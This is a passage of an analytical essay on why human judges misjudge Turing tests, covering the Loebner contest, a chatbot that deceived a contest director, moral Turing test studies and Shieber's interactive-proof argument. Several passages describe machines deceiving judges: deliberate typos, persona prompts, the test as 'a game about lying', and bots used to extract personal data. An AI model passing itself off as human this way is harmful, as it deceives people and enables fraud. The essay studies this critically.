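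The ban ruled out typing gibberish and repeating the same question several times, both of which Weintraub had suggested as ways to expose his own program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had written that restrictions on judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation" of what computers can do. The success of strange messages in Jones and Bergen's later games is consistent with this concern.

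The way judges were selected may also have shaped their expectations. They had talked to ELIZA during their interviews, and more than one said afterwards that this had raised their hopes and that the contest programs were disappointing.

### A judge who suspects nothing

Epstein later exchanged letters with a machine without knowing that there was anything to judge. The correspondence began on a dating site in 2006, according to the BBC's *Can a computer fool you into thinking it is human?* In Scientific American's *From Russia, with Love*, Epstein describes warm letters in broken English from a woman he calls Ivana. She first appeared to live in California, then admitted that she lived in Russia.

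After two months Epstein was uneasy, because she never phoned and was vague about meeting. Her letters kept returning to her mother and friends, and she ignored his remark about Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. In January she described a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. He checked the weather, found it had been snowing heavily at about −11°C, and asked her about it, but she didn't answer. He finally sent her a line of random letters, signed "With love", and received another long letter about her mother.

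Epstein wrote to a chatbot called Ivana for nearly four months, thinking it was a woman. He had directed the Loebner contest and was editing a 600-page book on the subject, so ignorance of such programs can't explain his mistake. He says he was fooled because he wanted to believe that Ivana cared about him, and because her poor English made him expect little of her letters. Eugene Goostman's programmers gave judges a similar reason to expect little when they presented their program as a Ukrainian boy.

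His low expectation of meeting a machine probably mattered too. Suppose someone thinks that one correspondent in a thousand is a program, and that a program is three times as likely as a person to ignore a question. It would take seven ignored questions to make a program the more likely explanation. This assumes that the reader is keeping count, and somebody who has never considered that a correspondent might be a program will explain each odd reply in another way.

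The random letters worked because a person who read them would have asked what they meant. Ivana's answer shows only that nobody had read the message, and a swindler pasting prewritten replies could have sent the same one. The random letters were still a much better test than the polite questions Epstein had been asking, and the rules of his own contest would have forbidden them.

A larger experiment shows that people rarely think of a machine unless prompted. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other.

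Participants first said which passage was better in various ways, without hearing anything about AI. When they were then asked who they thought had written the passages, only seven (2.5%) thought of a machine. To avoid suggesting AI, the researchers had listed only three groups of students and "some other source" as possible answers, so participants had to think of a machine themselves.

Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and showed them the same pairs again. Participants picked out the computer's passage 71% of the time on average, and 80% of them were right in more than half of the pairs. The researchers had predicted that participants would do no better than chance.

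The texts were the same both times, so they must have contained differences that participants could use even when almost nobody suspected a machine. But the announcement also told participants that exactly one passage in each pair was by a machine, which turned the task into a forced choice. In that format, 71% accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.78. Someone with that sensitivity who read a single passage and thought that machines were rare would seldom answer "machine", even if asked.

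People can judge poorly even when they have been warned, so the lack of a warning isn't the only reason for poor results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, describes one in which people who hadn't been warned were right 52% of the time. But 17 of the 30 studies gave no clear evidence that people could beat chance, so the lack of a warning may not explain that 52%.

### What judges think a machine would say

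In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, many of the judges who picked ELIZA over the real person did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One explained that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

ELIZA's habit of answering with questions can easily look like a person being difficult. Judges who know AI mainly from polite, helpful assistants may therefore conclude that they are talking to a human. A witness can win because it doesn't fit the judge's idea of a machine, as well as by resembling the judge's idea of a person, and ELIZA seems to have won some of its games because it didn't seem like a machine.

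GPT-4o with the plain prompt may have done no better than ELIZA because its style was too close to what judges expected of AI. Jones and Bergen's results can't show how often judges decided a game by expecting the AI to be polite, because judges gave their reasons only after choosing. Researchers could ask judges beforehand how they expect an AI to behave, then see whether those who expect politeness pick ELIZA as the human more often.

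AI21 Labs reports that many players of its online game *Human or Not?* took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person, although the company had designed most of its bots to make mistakes and use slang. Players also asked their partners where they came from or what they were doing, believing that a bot would have no personal history, but most of the bots could answer such questions.

Judges also have ideas about how machines reason. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test in 2000, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. They saw that a machine might fail because its answers were better than a person's, so they also proposed a version in which judges say which answer is more moral.

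GPT-4 did well in Aharoni and colleagues' version of the comparison but badly in the identification task. Before they knew a computer was involved, participants rated its passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', and agreed with them more, but saw no clear difference in compassion. The researchers had chosen the best of 68 students' answers, so GPT-4 wasn't being compared with careless writing.

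Participants may then have recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. When they explained their choices, 68% at least once described the computer's passage as more rational or less emotional. Aharoni told SciTechDaily that if they had done the study five to 10 years earlier, people might have been expected to spot the AI by its inferior answers. The Boston judge relied on a similar belief when wrongly deciding that Clay knew too much about Shakespeare to be human.

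Participants had clues other than quality. About 70% said the human and computer passages differed in word choice, and about as many mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. No one had told GPT-4 to imitate a person. The experiment shows that better reasoning can accompany detection, but researchers would need passages of equal length and similar style to find out whether the reasoning causes detection.

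Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, examined the belief that machines make decisions by calculation and people by feeling. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. Some scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Then 153 new participants judged whether a person or an AI had written each answer, and received a small bonus for each correct verdict. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one.

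Participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs against benefits, for example by counting lives saved. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect such reasoning from AI. Yet the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and the newer model was less willing in dilemmas like the footbridge. Treating willingness to sacrifice as a sign of a machine would therefore not help a judge, and could mislead them in dilemmas like the footbridge.

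People also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right. Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI, but disagreeing with an answer could also lead people to believe an AI wrote it. Somebody who finds an answer repugnant may decide that no person could have written it. In the hardest dilemmas, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, but tended to attribute the answers they liked to humans. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly labeling answers "human" or "AI" and measuring how much the label alone changes agreement.

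### How expectations go out of date

Knowing what machines can't do helps judges only until machines learn to do it. In 1991, fluent answers on any subject would have been excellent evidence of a person. Language models can now give such answers, and a judge may find ignorance more convincing. Politeness could also stop being a useful sign of a machine, because anyone can prompt a model to be rude.

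Expectations also change how often judges recognise people as human. Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that humans are easy to recognise when machines are poor, and that judges can be expected to mistake more people for machines as they become more confident in AI. The rates roughly fit this prediction. Judges called people human in about 85% of verdicts in 1991 and 77% in Eugene Goostman's games in 2014, compared with 66% to 73% in the large two-party tests of 2023 and 2024. But the tests differed in length, format and participants, so the decline is only suggestive.

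Knowing about language models may have helped judges more at first than it did later. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that in Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test, judges who said they knew more about these models were more accurate. Their later three-party games showed no consistent relationship between knowledge and accuracy. The knowledge may have gone out of date, but the later games also used a different format and had few verdicts per judge.

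Telling judges whether they were right doesn't necessarily improve their verdicts. In one experiment in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, half of the participants got this feedback after every rating, and it made no difference to the results. The sixteen short texts may have been too few to learn from, or they may not have contained any reliable sign that people could notice.

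A sign can also work on one kind of text and mislead on another. *Represented but misread* reports training a language model on 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The model's verdicts improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to rate the human ones as more likely to be AI, because what it had learned from news didn't hold for chat. People who learn to recognise AI from essays or work emails could make the same mistake when they judge a conversation.

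Researchers could measure how fast judges' expectations change by giving the same set of transcripts to new judges every year. A steady change in the verdicts would then have to come from the judges, provided each year's group came from a similar population.

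## What judges' mistakes imply for the test

Critics of the Turing test have long used judges' mistakes to argue that passing it means little. Their argument has three steps:

1. A pass shows only that the judges failed to tell the machine from a person.
2. Judges fail for reasons unrelated to the machine's abilities.
3. A pass therefore reveals little about the machine.

Judges' mistakes make a pass weak evidence about the machine only if most of them happen for reasons such as carelessness. If a few judges are careless but most fail because the machine talks so well, a pass is still good evidence about the machine.

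### When judges do more than fail to tell

Hayes and Ford (1995) argue in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that if a machine reliably passes, either it is genuinely intelligent or the judge "was not clever enough to ask sufficiently telling questions". Turing did not specify in his rules how clever or well informed the judge should be.

Hayes and Ford use the game between a man and a woman to show how a judge's knowledge can matter. They cite research suggesting that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, so a woman might say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this has a clue that other judges lack. Researchers can always discover more such differences, so nobody can list every revealing question, and a machine that fools today's judges may fail against better-informed ones.

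This objection applies whenever judges do no better than guessing, as in the Finnish experiment. It doesn't apply to GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which judges picked as the human too often to have been guessing, so we can learn something about the machine from that result. Jones and Bergen point out that, as far as they know, nobody has ever required a machine to beat people in order to pass.

### Why judges fail

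The philosopher Ned Block argues in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the result of the test depends on who the judge is. Someone who had never seen modern technology might think a radio was intelligent. An expert might recognise that an intelligent machine was a machine because it solved problems that people get wrong. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail and claimed only that passing was enough to show intelligence, but the radio is a counterexample even to that claim.

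Block's real example is the 1991 contest, where Weintraub's program fooled five of the ten judges. Shieber partly blamed the ban on "trickery or guile". But Block, who refereed in the judges' room, admits that he and the other referees didn't enforce it. He thinks most of the judges didn't know how to ask a tricky question anyway. If so, their inexperience explains more of the program's success than the rules do, although judges who had heard about the ban may have obeyed it without being made to.

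One judge, apparently by accident, exposed a weakness in the program by complaining that it was making things difficult and ending the sentence with "aren't you?" The program turned the complaint into a question but left "aren't you" on the end because, Block explains, its rules for swapping "I" and "you" couldn't handle such endings. A judge who knew how these programs worked would have recognised the fault, but one who didn't might have taken it for whimsy.

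Shieber also thinks that people are easy to fool because they readily find meaning in nonsense. His examples are newspaper horoscopes and clouds that look like ships. He doesn't consider this tendency a defect, since people need to notice subtle patterns to learn and communicate. If he is right, even careful judges will sometimes find meaning in a meaningless reply.

Jones and Bergen's results are better evidence for the second step than the early contests. With the plain prompt, judges picked GPT-4o as the human about as often as they picked ELIZA, though GPT-4o can do far more. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its underlying abilities. Win rates therefore don't track a machine's general ability. Jones and Bergen accept that ELIZA's successes partly confirm the worry that judges are gullible or inattentive.

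Still, judges' failures depend partly on the machine's abilities. ELIZA couldn't have followed the persona prompt, and keeping up a character in slang for five minutes takes some skill. *Cultural Competence in Context* similarly answers critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry by arguing that people ordinarily need to take part in a community for a long time before they can talk like a member. The second step is more convincing if it is limited to the claim that judges often fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning or knowledge.

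### Whether better experiments answer the objection

Warwick and Shah reply to Hayes and Ford that judges' fallibility indicates human imperfections more than a weakness of the test. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it useful to demonstrate people's "particular foibles". Warwick and Shah hope that studying these foibles will help engineers build better conversational systems.

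Learning how people think is a good reason to run the test, but it gives the test a different purpose, because mistakes that show how judges think may still show little about the machine. Warwick and Shah have a stronger reply when they say the test is meant to find out whether a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. If that means indistinguishable to people, only people can judge it.

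Jones and Bergen reply that the same judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine. Over many games, this comparison is strong evidence that a successful machine isn't as crude as ELIZA. A program with ELIZA's 23% win rate would have less than a 1% chance of winning at least 10 of 20 games, compared with 59% for a machine that judges couldn't tell from people. But the comparison doesn't rule out a better collection of tricks. Block imagines a government spending a fortune on a program of ELIZA's type, with replies prepared for every kind of question, and says that the program still wouldn't be intelligent.

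Jones and Bergen also argue, less convincingly, that superficial tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. If a judge always picks the witness who makes more typing errors, a machine that makes slightly more errors than most people will win most of its games, even if it resembles people in no other way. Everyday Finnish misled judges in much the same way, even though they could compare the machine with a real person.

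Block argues that choosing better judges would defeat the purpose of the test. He reads Turing as trying to define intelligence through behaviour alone, so the definition can't require a judge who is good at thinking. If the judge has to be good at thinking about thinking, the organisers might as well ask that judge directly which witnesses think. Even the best thinkers can be wrong, so their verdict wouldn't define thinking, though it would make it reasonable to believe that a machine thinks.

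Proudfoot denies that Turing was offering a behaviourist definition, citing Turing's 1948 remark about the observer's state of mind. Block's dilemma also matters less to an experimenter who wants evidence instead of a definition. The experimenter can choose judges by their record, for example by keeping those who recognise weaker machines nine times out of ten. This criterion relies only on the judges' behaviour, though judges who recognised old machines may still miss a new one.

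### Repeated questioning as a kind of proof

Although Shieber criticised the 1991 contest, he later defended Turing's test against another of Block's arguments. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes two camps of philosophers. One holds that intelligence, like a cold, has a hidden cause and symptoms that can be faked. Shieber places the philosopher Keith Gunderson in this camp and says Gunderson took the hidden cause to be flexibility of behaviour. A judge could easily fail to notice in five minutes of small talk that a machine lacks this flexibility.

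The other camp compares intelligence to fluency in Italian. If someone has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say they are only pretending to be fluent. But even on this view the judge matters, because a judge who knows no Italian might be fooled by nonsense that sounds Italian.

Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in an hour's conversation. If its programmers wrote the replies his Aunt Bubbles would give, the machine would do as well in the test as she would, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a jukebox". His argument doesn't depend on judges' mistakes, since even a perfect judge would find nothing wrong with the replies.

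Shieber answers that nobody could build such a machine. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and he estimates that the universe could store at most about 10<sup>200</sup> bits. Even a machine that used all of that storage couldn't cover every possible conversation longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute.

A machine might also pass by luck, and here Shieber borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier of something the verifier can't check directly. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points and asks which network it was. A prover who can tell the structures apart will always be right, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess and has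 a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

In a Turing test, the machine is the prover and the judge is the verifier. Shieber supposes that a machine has a general ability to converse if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The judge tries k conversations at random and accepts the machine if it does well in at least 75% of them. The chance of accepting a machine that lacks the ability is then below

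e<sup>−k/16</sup>

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. This is only an upper limit. A machine that replies sensibly in exactly half of all conversations would reach 75 out of 100 about once in 3.5 million attempts.

Repeated questioning makes a machine very unlikely to pass by luck, but it doesn't correct judges who keep making the same mistake. In the network example, the verifier knows the right answer because she picked the network. A judge has to decide whether each reply is sensible, and Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge decides correctly.

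Suppose a machine does well in only 40% of conversations, and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the others. On average, the judge will accept 76% of the machine's conversations, which is above the pass mark. The machine would pass about 64% of the time with 100 conversations and 78% with 1,000, so using more conversations would make the wrong result more likely.

The calculation also assumes that the judge samples from everything people could say. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in most games and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. Thousands more games like these would be good evidence that a machine can make small talk, but not that it can handle any conversation.

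Shieber warns that a judge who asks only about subjects a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript that proves nothing about the program's general ability. The 1991 contest had a similar weakness because it limited each program to its own topic. Shieber says an interactive proof convinces only the verifier, in this case the judge, because outsiders can't be sure how the judge chose the questions. People who read that a machine has passed therefore have to trust the judges and organisers.

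The proof also fails if the witness can get answers from someone else. Block describes a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and plays well by copying each one's moves against the other. A program in a three-party test could similarly borrow from the human's replies if it saw them, which is why Jones and Bergen kept the two conversations separate.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument about stored replies. He leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. The argument from unreliable judges could be one, because his proof depends on the judge being able to recognise a bad reply.

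### A result that belongs to the pair

*Cultural Competence in Context* treats a pass as a comparison between the machine's fluency and the judges' ability to tell members of a group from outsiders. A crude program can pass and a fluent one can fail, depending on the judges, so a pass doesn't show how fluent the machine is unless researchers also know how good the judges are.

The paper lists at least four things that affect the result: the model's competence in the subject, its prompt, the signs of expertise that the human participants share, and how well those participants understand what AI can do. The first two concern the machine, though people often write the prompt. Segersven and Arminen conclude from their test with rock climbers that a language model's skills ultimately come from "human-AI ensembles".

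In Jones and Bergen's games, Llama with the plain prompt passed with one group of judges and failed with another. Online participants picked it as the human in 33 of 70 games (47%), which is not significantly below half, so it passed by Jones and Bergen's criterion. Undergraduates who shared a campus picked it in only 14 of 53 games (26%), so it clearly failed with them. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt showed the same pattern. For the two models together, the gap between the groups is about 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 29).

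Whether Llama with the plain prompt "passes the Turing test" depends on who the judges are. The hidden humans matter too, because the students compared Llama with fellow students, while the online participants compared it with other online participants. The prompts also differed slightly, since each contained information about the group taking part.

These results don't show that belonging to a community helped the students, who may simply have been better judges. The students also did better against ELIZA, which a judge can expose without knowing anything about the campus. Their lead in sensitivity (d') was about 0.4 against ELIZA and 0.8 against Llama with the plain prompt, but there were too few games to tell whether the lead against Llama was larger. Either way, whether the machine passed depended on both the machine and the judges, as the Finnish researchers' account predicts.

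When judges are unreliable, a pass may tell researchers little about the machine by itself, but it does show that people like those judges have trouble telling that machine, with that prompt, from a person. How useful this is depends on what the researchers want to know.

### Evidence of intelligence

According to Jones and Bergen, Turing suggested that if people can't tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Unreliable judges seriously weaken this inference. They may not ask questions that require intelligence or give the machine credit for a clever answer. A machine may even do better on the test by giving less knowledgeable answers than it could.

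Long before language models, Hayes and Ford objected that the test calls for "an artificial con artist", because a machine has to conceal any inhuman talents and persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. One winner of the Loebner contest sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. In UC San Diego's account of the newer experiments, Jones similarly calls the test "a game about lying for the models".

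For practical purposes, Block recommends testing whether a machine can play chess or diagnose pneumonia by watching it try. Jones and Bergen reply that many standard tests of AI are narrow and fixed, while a judge can ask about anything and follow up a weak answer. That flexibility helps only if judges use it. Jones and Bergen recommend treating a pass as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

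### Evidence of humanlikeness

Bergen says in the university's account that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Humanlikeness could mean that a machine behaves as people do, or that it seems human to the judges. Unreliable judges undermine conclusions about how the machine behaves, but not about how it seems to them, because those conclusions concern the judges' own impressions.

Winning the test can be very different from being indistinguishable from people. GPT-4.5 with a persona won well over half its games, while a machine that behaved exactly like people would have won only about half. Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine that wins more often has failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another. This explains how a machine can win more than half its games, but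 it doesn't make the machine indistinguishable from the people it beat.

How human a machine seems also depends on what machines can already do. Hayes and Ford recall that the philosopher Blaise Pascal astonished European scholars some three hundred years earlier with a machine that did arithmetic, which few people could do then. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate. The same win rate may therefore mean different things in different decades.

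### Evidence that people can be deceived

A test can show that a machine can deceive people even if the judges are unreliable. A person who takes a machine for a human because of a spelling mistake has been deceived just as much as one who had a better reason. Researchers who want to know how often this happens need to measure ordinary judges' mistakes, and for that purpose Warwick and Shah's defence of fallible judges works well.

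For the results to apply outside the test, the judges and their situation still have to resemble those found there. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one witness was a machine and could compare it with a person. Someone who receives a message from a stranger usually has neither advantage, so the experiments may understate how easily a machine can go unnoticed. They could also overstate it, because people with money at stake might pay closer attention than volunteers playing for course credit or a fee.

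Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. To do that, a bot has to persuade people as well as seem human, and the games didn't test whether judges would do what a bot asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well machines could keep up a deception.

Jones and Bergen also describe harms that don't require fraud. Machines that pass as people could take over work that consists of short exchanges, or replace some conversations with friends and partners. They compare such "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money, which lowers the value of real money. These are predictions, and the experiments show only that people can fail to notice the substitution for up to 15 minutes.

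A machine can also be dangerous without passing the Turing test. A program that fools only a quarter of the people it talks to fails by most standards, but a swindler can use it on thousands of people and needs only some of them to believe it.
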